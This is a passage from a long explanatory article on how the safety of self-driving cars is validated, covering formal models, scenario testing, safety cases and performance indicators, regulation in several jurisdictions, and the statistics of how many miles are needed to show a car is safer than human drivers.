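In this test, if the front car is 5 meters long, the stationary vehicle is 74 meters away when it comes into view. With a half-second response and braking at 6 m/s², the self-driving car needs 90 meters to stop, so it will hit the vehicle at about 31 mph unless it can swerve or brake harder. This happens even though the self-driving car was following at 39 meters, exactly the gap that RSS required. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss almost the same case. They let a car assume that the driver ahead is also keeping a safe distance, because otherwise it could not drive at normal highway gaps. Their proof relies on that assumption, which is false in this test.

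The number of tests grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten values for each of three parameters make 1,000 concrete scenarios, and six parameters make a million. PEGASUS organized the parameters in six layers: the road itself, signs and barriers, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving road users, weather, and digital information. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), which adapts the approach to farm machinery, describes how engineers then store the scenarios and pass criteria in a shared database and run the scenarios in simulation, on proving grounds and finally in real traffic.

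Scenarios can come from experts, who work from specifications and accident reports, or from recorded driving, as *A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) explains. Engineers can also check each source against the other. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes a process in which they match each recorded event to a logical scenario and create a new one if none fits.

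ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), turned this kind of work into an international standard for limited-access highways. Under the standard, engineers begin with risk factors, meaning anything in a situation that makes harm more likely or more severe. These may come from traffic, limits on perception or the control of the vehicle. In the example above, the swerve is a traffic factor, the hidden vehicle is a perception factor, and a wet road would add a control factor. One possible pass mark requires the car to prevent any accident that a competent and careful human driver would have prevented. Such a driver might well have crashed in the 74-meter case, so the car would not necessarily fail for crashing there.

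The analysis under ISO 34502 depends mostly on the road and very little on the system under test, so a regulator can use one scenario catalogue for many manufacturers. However, engineers need other methods to find the weaknesses of a particular system, such as a network that misclassifies a certain kind of object.

### When the assumptions are wrong

In the earlier example, the rear car's following distance was based on the front car braking at no more than 8 m/s². If the front car has better tires and brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car could hit it at about 26 mph, even though it kept the required distance and responded properly. Koopman and colleagues list many ways such numbers can be wrong. Owners fit stronger brakes, and ice, slopes and curves reduce the grip available for stopping. The rear car's own brakes may also be wet, worn or overheated.

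If a developer assumes the worst case, that the front car might stop instantly, the 39-meter gap becomes 95 meters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that a car can't determine how hard the one in front can brake, and that a more cautious value makes the proof hold more often but slows traffic. They want regulators to choose the values, which could differ for wet or icy roads. This is sensible, since the acceptable level of risk is a public question, but a driver could still brake harder than the value regulators choose.

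Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating domain into many small regions, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, each with its own proof. The uncertainty is then whether the car has correctly identified its region. *VLM-CASE* (2026) extends the idea by using a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to adapt the safety limits to the surroundings. This could make the limits fit the road much better, but the proof then depends on a learned model that may be wrong about the road, which is the sort of component the formal rules were supposed to constrain.

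### When the car doesn't see

RSS can't help a car that has failed to notice a pedestrian. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception separately, and they want dangerous sensing errors to occur less than once per billion hours. Testing for that rate directly would again require the billion hours of driving that they had called infeasible.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes redundancy to reduce the data needed for validation. Three subsystems, built on different technologies, decide by majority vote whether a situation is dangerous. If each makes a dangerous error of either kind (missing a real danger or reporting a false one) with probability at most $p$ per hour, then the probability that the majority is wrong is at most $6cp^2$, where $c$ measures how much more often two subsystems fail together than they would by chance. If $c$ is close to 1, each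 subsystem needs an error rate of only about one in 100,000 hours to keep the majority's error rate below one in a billion hours, and a developer can check each subsystem's rate with recorded data.

The amount of data needed depends on $c$. If $c$ is 100, each subsystem needs ten times as much data, and if the subsystems always fail together, the developer is back to a billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue from physics that $c$ should be small. Radar, for instance, works in bad weather but makes errors around metal objects, while cameras can handle metal objects but work poorly in bad weather. This argument is plausible, but measuring $c$ directly means counting joint failures, which are about as rare as the events the method was meant to avoid counting.

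*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues instead that a sensing error should count only if it could lead to a crash. Missing a car a mile away doesn't matter, and missing one in a single frame out of 60 may not either. This makes the target easier to reach. But the paper understates the danger of false alarms, which it says won't cause a crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already warned that braking hard at high speed for an object that isn't there can be dangerous when another car is close behind.

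Mobileye still separates perception from decisions. The company can measure how often its perception is wrong, using recordings from billions of miles driven by customers with its driver-assistance products, because whether there was a car ahead is a matter of fact. Whether the car should have yielded is a matter of judgment, so for decisions Mobileye relies on RSS and aims for "zero events". The company most closely associated with formal proof therefore also uses deployment data for validation, in the part of the system where it can tell clearly from the data whether the system was right.

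### A list that nobody can finish

In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues criticized scenario testing because a car that passes every test on a list may fail in a slightly different situation, especially if its developers tuned it to pass. ISO 34502 has an annex on randomly varied tests for finding unknown critical scenarios. Random variation can reveal bad combinations of speed, distance and weather, but it won't add a parameter that nobody thought of.

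Two of the three, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, now sound more confident. Their *Driving The Long Tail* (2026) calls the long tail huge but "enumerable" with the right tools. Their AI agent, Meteor, analyzes a model's mistakes and generates hypotheses about what they have in common. One example hypothesis is that the model recognizes people only when a head, a torso and legs are visible. Meteor then searches millions of hours of driving data for similar images, such as people half hidden by a car hood, and checks whether the model keeps failing. If it does, the examples go into the training data, with generated video where real footage is scarce.

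The aim is to reduce the worst failure in any named kind of scenario, because a good average can hide it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road.

Advocates of formal models also argue that a developer can't solve the problem by collecting more of the same data. *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) cites the finding that language models' errors fall very slowly as training data grows. At the rate the paper uses, cutting errors a hundredfold takes 10²⁰ times as much data. The paper then analyzes a simplified network trained on data where common situations have several right answers and outweigh the rare ones. In this setting, a situation that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much training.

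If that holds for real cars, it weakens the case for fleet data even in training, where that case is otherwise strongest. But the proof is for a network with a single hidden layer, and Mobileye competes with companies that rely on scale. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept that searching a fleet for rare events helps, which is what Tesla's triggers do.

Meteor is a good reply to the complaint that people can't think of everything, since it finds failures that no engineer proposed. The list is still incomplete because the agent starts from mistakes on data already collected, and the post includes no estimate of how many kinds of failure it misses. Shashua seems to accept that some failures will remain. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, he said in 2025 that the methods of ISO 21448 should eliminate reproducible errors, such as failing to see a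 baby lying in the road, while redundancy has to catch rare and unpredictable ones.

Outside approval doesn't guarantee that a company has identified every hazard either. In March 2026 the testing organization TÜV SÜD issued a formal recommendation for Mobileye's safety management system under EU rules, according to S&P Global's *TÜV SÜD issues formal recommendation for Mobileye safety management system*. Mobileye's headline used the word "certifies", but the assessment covered how the company manages safety and did not establish that its list of hazards is complete.

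A developer can at least estimate how incomplete a scenario library is by counting how often cars meet events that fit none of its scenarios. If engineers find two such events in a million miles of recordings, cars in that operating domain probably meet a new kind of event about once every 500,000 miles. The estimate doesn't show how many of those events would end in a crash, and its accuracy depends on the system that flags unusual events for the engineers to review.

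## The case for a safety argument that is checked against road data

By counting events on the road that fit no known scenario, developers can check an assumption they made before release. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher long at Carnegie Mellon University, wants them to check every important claim they make about a car against road data. They would use structured validation to justify the first driverless trip, then use deployment data to find where that justification was wrong. Waymo describes its own process in much the same way, and the United Nations and the European Union have written versions of the idea into their vehicle rules.

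### A safety case for one hazard

The justification is a safety case, which consists of claims, evidence and an argument linking them. Waymo's account of its own method, *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), traces the practice to other industries, which often adopted it after a disaster such as the one on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

Consider a pedestrian who walks out from behind a parked van. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The developer wants to claim that on streets with a 25 mph limit, the risk of hitting her is acceptably low. She walks at 1.5 meters per second and the car leaves 1.5 meters between itself and the van, so she is visible for one second before she enters its path. Suppose the car is also one second away when she appears, responds in half a second, and then brakes at 8 m/s². At 25 mph it hits her at about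 13 mph. At 18 mph it stops just in time. The developer therefore makes the car slow to 18 mph whenever it passes a vehicle that could hide someone, and the argument now depends on four smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| The car slows to 18 mph before it passes a vehicle that could hide a person. | Simulated drives past 50,000 recorded vans. The car was too fast in 20. | Few of the recordings come from night drives. |
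| The car starts braking within half a second of the pedestrian's appearance. | Track tests with a moving dummy, plus the perception software's error rates on labeled recordings. | The dummy is the size of an adult. |
| The brakes deliver 8 m/s². | Brake tests on dry and wet asphalt. | Ice is outside the operating domain. |
| People rarely come out faster than 1.5 m/s. | In recorded traffic, one person in 50 ran. | Few of the recordings come from streets near schools. |

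The argument is weakest in the last row. A child running at 3 m/s is visible for only half a second, which is the car's response time. If the car is half a second away when she appears, it will hit her before it starts to brake, and driving more slowly would soften the impact without preventing it. So the developer can't claim that the car always stops, and must either estimate how often children run out at the wrong moment and show that the remaining risk is below the limit it has set, or keep the cars away from schools at certain hours.

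A reviewer can challenge each row separately, for example by asking for more tests at night or with a child-sized dummy, which is not possible with a mileage total.

### Measurements that show when a claim is false

The best-known standard for these documents is UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories, a US standards body, first published in April 2020. Koopman led the drafting. The standard is voluntary and sets no maximum crash rate. It lists the topics a safety case has to address, including many prompts about unusual conditions that the safety case's writers might forget, and leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) gives the example of a developer who claims that the car's perception works well enough. The developer must report at least how often the car misses objects and how often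 it detects objects that aren't there, but may decide how to measure both.

UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators. Each one is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the developer has to fix either the car or the argument, even if nobody has been hurt.

For the parked van, one indicator would be the share of passes in which the car exceeded 18 mph, with a threshold of perhaps one in 1,000. Another would be the delay between a pedestrian's appearance and the start of braking. A third would be the share of people coming out from behind vehicles who are running. If the fleet finds that one person in 20 is running, and the developer assumed one in 50, the developer can learn without any car coming close to hitting anyone that it underestimated the rate by a factor of two and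 a half.

Engineers can also check indicators like these quickly. If a thousand cars each pass 200 parked vans a day, they make 200,000 passes. At the threshold of one in 1,000, about 200 of those would be too fast, so engineers could tell within a day whether the fleet was within that threshold. The same fleet might take years to record enough pedestrian collisions to calculate a rate.

In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner propose a way to decide whether to release a self-driving car, since that decision can't wait for crash data. They would base it on a practicable amount of testing, rigorous engineering, a strong safety culture, and a commitment to act on feedback from the field. The developer could then release the car with less certainty than traditional safety methods would demand, but would have to monitor it more strictly afterwards.

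Another reason is that a true claim can become false. A city may repaint its crosswalks, or people may start riding a new kind of scooter that is faster than any in the developer's recordings. An argument written before release can't account for such changes unless somebody keeps checking its assumptions.

The exchange that Koopman and Wagner propose puts people at risk, including pedestrians who never agreed to it. It is reasonable only if the company actually restricts the cars when an indicator crosses its threshold, which is why Koopman and Wagner emphasize safety culture so heavily.

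Indicators can also fail. If the software never detects a pedestrian, it won't log a slow response to her, so engineers need another check, such as more powerful software that reviews the recordings afterwards. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) proposes further indicators to monitor whether the original ones still work. A hazard that nobody made a claim about has no indicator of its own. Developers can only hope to catch it with broader measurements, such as counts of near misses and unexplained hard braking.

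### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo's safety case covers its whole driverless taxi service, including dispatch, roadside assistance and the remote staff who advise the cars. Favarò and colleagues divide the work into three phases. During development, engineers build safety into the design. At a readiness review, Waymo predicts how a particular version will perform in a particular deployment. After release, the company compares the prediction with what happens on the road. Favarò and colleagues accept that it will take years of driving to gain high confidence in the crash statistics.

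*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses at the readiness review. Several compare the car with human drivers. In collision avoidance tests, another road user creates the danger, and Waymo compares the car's outcome with that of a simulated driver who is sober and already looking at the conflict. Another criterion compares the car's predicted crash rate per million miles, at each level of severity, with a human benchmark.

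Other criteria cover problems that an average crash rate would hide, including blocked traffic, broken road rules, and behavior near pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo also tracks how fast it is still discovering new situations that could cause serious injuries, which gives some idea of how incomplete its list is. The remaining criteria mostly concern whether people have finished the necessary work, such as analyzing each hazard and resolving each serious bug.

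Mobileye objected that any software change resets the mileage count. Waymo addresses this by combining tests of the new version with deployment data from older versions that behave similarly enough. This is sensible because a new version seldom changes everything, but Waymo itself decides which versions are similar enough.

The expert responsible for each method writes a report on the new version, a committee of senior leaders turns the reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. No formula combines the twelve results, and no criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past.

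The Safety Board also decides how to release the new version. It can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, introduce the version in a few cars at a time, cap the fleet's total mileage, and divide that mileage among cities according to how well Waymo understands each one. A mileage cap limits the number of crashes if the predicted crash rate is too low. Suppose a company predicts one injury crash per 2 million miles and allows 200,000 miles in the first stage. If the true rate is ten times the predicted rate, the company should expect about one injury crash before the stage ends. Without a cap, the fleet might have dozens before anyone was sure there was a problem.

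Because of the cap, crashes alone are also a poor test of the prediction. In the same example, the fleet would have a 37 percent chance of finishing the first stage without an injury crash even though the prediction was badly wrong. Waymo therefore needs to track events that are more common than crashes during a staged release. Its monitoring team can suspend all or part of the service if it finds a new source of risk.

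Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says that no self-driving company had previously shared so much detail about its safety processes. The detail is useful, but Waymo has not published the safety case itself or the targets for most of the criteria. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators first need to agree on which metrics to use. For now, outsiders can see what Waymo measures but not what result would stop a release. They also know that the process is fallible, because Waymo has had to recall software that passed it.

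### Approval before sale

In much of the world, a government authority must approve a type of vehicle before a company can sell it. The United Nations forum that writes vehicle rules for these countries adopted its first global regulations for fully automated driving on June 24, 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

Under the new rules, a manufacturer must have a safety management system, which is an organized way to find and control risks throughout a vehicle's life. It must also have a safety case, and it must monitor its cars on the road and report what it finds. Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, explained that the rules rely more on these three requirements than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulations.

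Tests still matter as evidence. The manufacturer must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Authorities can then audit the company, ask for demonstrations or require more tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). For the parked van, an authority might ask how the developer identified the hazard, check the simulator against track results, run the dummy test itself, and ride in the car down a street full of vans. After approval, it would read the developer's reports on how the cars behaved on such streets.

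These rules come in two forms. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognize one another's approvals. Governments have six months to object to the draft, which the Secretary-General received on July 28, 2026, so the regulation can't take effect before late January 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The parallel Global Technical Regulation is open to countries with other systems, including the United States, but each country has to write it into its own law before it binds manufacturers there. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organizations, welcomes both in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but describes them as a beginning, "rather than the definitive validation of this technology".

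*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets similar rules for fully automated vehicles in the EU. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management, assess its analysis of the system, and test the vehicle on tracks and roads. The manufacturer must also report safety problems in service. The regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible limit, which is a tenth of the human rate that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used, but a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify the choice.

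The EU regulation uses human driving as its baseline, but *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* finds it unclear how a manufacturer should deal with concerns that don't appear in net accident statistics. One such concern is a car that rarely crashes but keeps blocking fire engines.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is a harder standard than matching the average driver. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorized car drives, and government inspectors will investigate serious incidents. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

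### Self-certification in the United States

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards set by NHTSA. The agency checks compliance afterwards and does not approve vehicles before sale. Most of the standards concern equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and none requires a company to show that its software drives safely.

Under this system, Tesla had certified that its Cybercabs met every applicable federal standard, although they have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It put the first ones into commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit, numbered AQ26002, the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of cars at about 1,000 and lists, among the audit's questions, how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards did not apply.

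Under the braking standard, "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", but the Cybercab has no such control. Tesla will probably argue that rules written for human drivers don't apply to a car without one, according to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla could have asked for permission first. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, petitioned NHTSA over its own vehicle and won approval in July, according to *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026).

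On September 10, NHTSA sent Tesla a Special Order with 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath or face penalties of up to $139 million. Tesla asked for eight weeks beyond the September 30 deadline, and the agency gave it until October 30. The public version of Tesla's reply consists of one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that some requests concerned temporary controls that Tesla might have fitted to certify the car.

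The audit is about equipment and paperwork, so its outcome will be weak evidence of how well the Cybercab drives. Tesla could win because the pedal rule makes no sense for a driverless car, even if the Cybercab drives dangerously, or lose even if it drives very well.

NHTSA is now rewriting some of the old standards, including those on brake pedals and mirrors. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports eight such projects in the past year and says the existing standards apply until the agency finishes. Separately, NHTSA plans to ask for public comment on how to assess automated driving. The plan's entry in the Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda describes tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". Such tests suit self-certification because a manufacturer can run them and know whether it has passed, but they have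 the same weakness as any fixed list of scenarios.

The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a bill Representative Bob Latta introduced in Congress on February 5, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case for each version of a driving system before selling it. According to PolicyRisk's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, the case would cover the hardware and software, the operating domain, the hazard analysis and the skills the system needs, and the government would have to issue detailed rules by September 30, 2027.

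The bill's prospects are uncertain. A House panel advanced it by 12 votes to 11 on February 10 (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*). In June the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) was still unsure whether the full committee would agree on a general self-driving bill, although a separate bill with rules for commercial vehicles had made progress. For now, California requires safety cases, but there is no federal requirement.

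An earlier draft of the bill would have let manufacturers certify their own safety cases, according to Smart Cities Dive. In 2021, Waymo had proposed self-certified cases as a first step. The draft would also have stopped states from regulating automated vehicles whose makers had filed a safety case with NHTSA. If both provisions became law, a company could avoid much of today's state oversight by writing and certifying its own safety case.

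### Companies that grade their own work

Even without such a law, the company usually writes the case, chooses the limits and decides whether it has met them. Koopman and Widen point out that UL 4600 lets whoever writes a safety case define what "safe" means, so a company with a weak definition could write a logically valid case for a dangerous car. UL 4600 does discourage this by prompting companies to consider awkward conditions and strongly recommending that they add up all the separate risks.

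A safety case can be biased even when its writers are honest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that supports that conclusion. Waymo tries to counter this by including columns for limitations and counterarguments in its safety case. The people who write the case are separate from the engineers whose methods they describe, and another reviewer looks for bias. These precautions are useful, but in the process that Favarò and colleagues describe, all of these people work inside the company.

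The usual reply is that an independent assessor should examine the safety case. That means little unless the assessor can see the underlying evidence and refuse approval. European authorities can do both. NHTSA can demand evidence under oath, but normally only after the cars are on the road. The Cybercab audit shows how little of that evidence the public may get to see. A private assessor has even less power because the company it assesses is also its customer.

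An assessor may also share the developer's mistakes. Even after reading the whole argument about the parked van, the assessor may find it reasonable that only one person in 50 runs into the road. Fleet data can correct them both, provided that the developer set the threshold before release and someone outside the company can see when the cars cross it.

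## How many miles would be enough

A day of fleet data may be enough to check whether self-driving cars keep to a speed limit when passing parked vans. Checking whether they meet a threshold for deaths takes far longer, because Americans drive about 90 million miles for each road death, and safer cars would drive even further. Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 how much driving that would take, and their calculation is still central to the dispute.

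### Miles without a failure

Suppose a car has a probability $F$ of killing someone in any given mile. Its chance of getting through one mile without a death is $R = 1 - F$, and its chance of getting through $n$ miles is $R^n$. If $F$ is the human rate and $n$ is large enough to make $R^n$ equal to 5%, then a fleet no safer than human drivers would complete those miles without a death only one time in 20. A fleet that does complete them has shown with 95% confidence that its rate is below the human one. For any confidence level $C$,

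$$C = 1 - R^n \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

When $F$ is small, $\ln(R)$ is almost exactly $-F$, and $\ln(0.05)$ is about $-3$, so at 95% confidence the formula simplifies to $n \approx 3/F$. For example, showing that an event happens less than once per 1,000 miles takes about 3,000 miles of driving without the event.

Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and calculated that 95% confidence would take 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Lowering the confidence level to 50%, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, would cut the distance to 64 million miles, while raising it to 99% would increase the distance to 422 million.

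Real fleets will eventually have deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it takes to measure a rate that isn't zero. A count of $x$ random events typically varies by about $\sqrt{x}$, which is a fraction $1/\sqrt{x}$ of the count. Estimating a rate to within 20% with 95% confidence therefore takes $(1.96/0.2)^2$, or about 96 events, where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for that confidence level. At the death rate for human drivers, a fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to have 96 deaths.

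The hardest of their questions was how to show that the cars are better than human drivers by a given amount:

$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{z_\alpha + z_\beta}{H - \lambda}\right)^2$$

Here $H$ is the human rate and $\lambda$ is the cars' true rate. Setting $z_\alpha = 1.645$ gives 95% confidence, and $z_\beta = 0.842$ gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the test will detect a real improvement. If the cars' death rate is 20% below the human rate, the test requires 11 billion miles. With 5 billion, it would miss the improvement half the time.

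Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths and need far fewer miles:

| What the miles have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, given no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
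| The rate is 20% below the human rate, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Counting crashes, as in the last column, would take fewer miles than counting deaths. Peter Bishop, chief scientist at the safety consultancy Adelard, proposed this on an engineers' mailing list within days of the RAND report. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) argued that crashes are the right thing to count because seat belts and airbags will go on preventing deaths whoever is driving. He estimated that about a million miles would be enough, which a hundred cars could drive in a year.

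Estimating deaths from crash counts works if driverless crashes are as deadly as human ones, and they may not be. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. Software that never tailgates could halve the number of crashes by eliminating minor collisions, yet still fail to detect a stopped truck at highway speed. If its remaining crashes were on average three times as deadly as human drivers' crashes, it would kill 50% more people over the same distance. Crash counts are still the best early evidence, especially when sorted by severity.

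### The same sums for today's fleets

The benchmark, the US death rate, is almost the same as in 2013. It rose to 1.38 per 100 million miles in 2021 and fell back to 1.10 in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). The National Safety Council, a nonprofit that makes its own estimates, put the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.12 in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*. At a rate of 1.10, the first number in the table becomes 272 million miles.

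Fleets, however, are now much larger. Kalra and Paddock considered a fleet of a hundred test cars, which would take about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Tesla's customers were driving 29 million miles a day in spring 2026. At that rate, they pass 275 million miles in under ten days and 11 billion in about 13 months. Tesla's fleet now drives enough miles to measure a death rate, but Tesla still can't measure one for its software because people supervised those miles.

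Driverless totals are much smaller. Waymo's 270 million miles are close to what the easiest test requires, if nobody was killed. Tesla's unsupervised total was nearly 2 million miles in October 2026. Even without a death, that distance would show only that the cars kill fewer than 150 people per 100 million miles, a limit more than 130 times the human rate.

### Why a large improvement is easier to show

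Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths, and cars that are 20% safer would cause about 99. Chance alone moves counts of this size up or down by about ten, so a gap of 25 is barely large enough to distinguish from chance. The miles needed to detect an improvement $A$ are proportional to $(1-A)/A^2$, which rises steeply as $A$ gets smaller. A 10% improvement takes 51 billion miles to detect, and a 5% improvement takes 215 billion.

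Large improvements take fewer miles to demonstrate. Suppose the cars' true death rate is 80% below the human one. In 580 million miles, human drivers would cause about 6.3 deaths on average, and the cars would cause about 1.3. A regulator could pass a fleet that has at most two deaths over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would pass 5% of the time, and the safer fleet would pass 87% of the time. Tesla's customers drive 580 million miles in 20 days. Waymo's driverless fleet had covered a little under half that distance.

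The figure of 580 million miles comes from an exact test based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. Kalra and Paddock's formula would give only 177 million, but it uses an approximation meant for more than 30 events. Over that distance, the safer cars would cause less than half a death on average. For a 50% improvement, the exact test requires about 1.8 billion miles with no more than 12 deaths.

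If cars could go on sale once they were 10% safer than the average driver, it would take 51 billion miles of driving to confirm from deaths alone that a car had met the standard. Kalra and Paddock mention a weaker standard, which requires only that the cars are not worse than human drivers by more than a small margin. Proving this takes fewer miles if the cars are in fact much better, but the public would have to accept cars that might be worse by that margin.

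### What the formulas take for granted

These numbers all depend on the assumption that every mile carries the same small chance of disaster, whatever happened in the others. Zhao, Salako and colleagues consider this an acceptable approximation in many practical cases but warn that it may not hold (*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020).

A mile on a wet highway at night is more dangerous than a mile in a parking lot at noon, so an average death rate is useful if the cars keep driving the same mix of roads and conditions, but misleading if the mix changes. NHTSA's estimates for 2025 include 0.57 deaths per 100 million miles in Massachusetts and 1.50 in Arizona, and a few states fall outside that range. Compared with the national average, a fleet exactly as dangerous as the local drivers would look 48% safer in Massachusetts and 36% more dangerous in Arizona. To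 show that its fleet is as safe as the local drivers, a company would need about 200 million miles without a death in Arizona and 526 million in Massachusetts.

Even the human fatality rate for the right state may be a poor benchmark. The national rate includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. Leaving them out lowers the human rate and raises the number of miles required. Kalra and Paddock also assumed the human rate was known exactly, which made their results optimistic. The rate changes from year to year, and police reports may miss a quarter of injuries and 60% of crashes.

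Large fleets strain the independence assumption most. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so one bad map update or a citywide power failure that darkens the traffic lights can cause the same mistake in hundreds of cars on the same afternoon. If deaths came in pairs, a company would need 550 million miles without a death instead of 275 million, because half as many separate events would produce the same number of deaths. Accumulating the miles quickly makes the problem worse, since a fleet that drives 275 million miles in ten days in July covers a huge number of streets but never drives in snow.

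*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) includes doubt about whether tests are independent in the calculation, and uses the average human driver as one of its benchmarks. It finds that an assessor's confidence can approach certainty when the record includes some failures. A plausible reason is that isolated failures are evidence that failures don't come in bunches, and a clean record contains no such evidence.

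The calculation also needs a record of what kind of error occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that decides whether to let the car continue or to intervene. In their example, it makes four errors in 50,000 decisions. Two are needless interventions and two are missed dangers, but a log that records only "error" would not distinguish them. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who tries to be cautious with such a log can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

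### When the software changes

Mobileye objected that a software change restarts the count. If a driverless fleet covers 4 million miles a week and receives a new version every six weeks, each version drives 24 million miles. If nobody dies, the shortcut gives an upper bound of $3/24{,}000{,}000$ deaths per mile, or 12.5 per 100 million miles, which is 11 times the human rate. To lower the bound to the human rate, the company would have to keep the software unchanged for about 16 months.

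The same six weeks are enough to learn a lot about less serious harms. Under the rule that allows two events, a fleet can show an 80% reduction in reported crashes after 3.3 million miles and in reported injuries after 8.2 million. This fleet would cover those distances in about one week and two weeks, respectively. So a company can check every version for crashes and injuries, but for deaths it has to rely on evidence from earlier versions or from sources other than road driving.

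Borrowing miles from earlier versions would be safe if each update could only improve the software. But Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be than the old one. In some large systems, repairs eventually became as likely to do harm as good.

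Successful repairs also improve reliability less and less, because the faults that show up most often are fixed first. In figures Littlewood and Strigini give for a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. In data from other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

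Projecting the trend in failure rates forward doesn't help much either. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA tried this on an experimental program that failed on 98% of inputs after engineers had fixed one bug and on 0.08% after they had fixed six. The goal was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculated that, even if the trend held perfectly, engineers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach that goal, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

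This problem is less severe for cars. At 30 mph, there is about one death per 3 million hours of human driving, which Butler and Finelli would class as "moderate" reliability, though near the upper end. Flight software has to be thousands of times more reliable, and there are far more cars than airliners to test. But a car ten times safer than human drivers would fall into Butler and Finelli's top class, for which they considered statistical proof infeasible.

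### Starting from something other than ignorance

So far, the calculations have ignored everything a developer knows before its cars reach the road. If road miles are the only evidence, they support surprisingly weak predictions. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that a system will run for a further time $t$ without failing, after it has already run for a time $t_0$, is

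$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A fleet that has driven 10 million miles without a death has a 50% chance of driving another 10 million without one, but only a 9% chance of driving another 100 million. This is a good reason to expand a service in stages, with each stage adding not many more miles than the fleet has already driven without a death. Salako and Muhammad describe a roughly similar technique called confidence bootstrapping, in which the assessor makes a cautious prediction for a limited stretch of future driving, then extends it as the safe miles accumulate.

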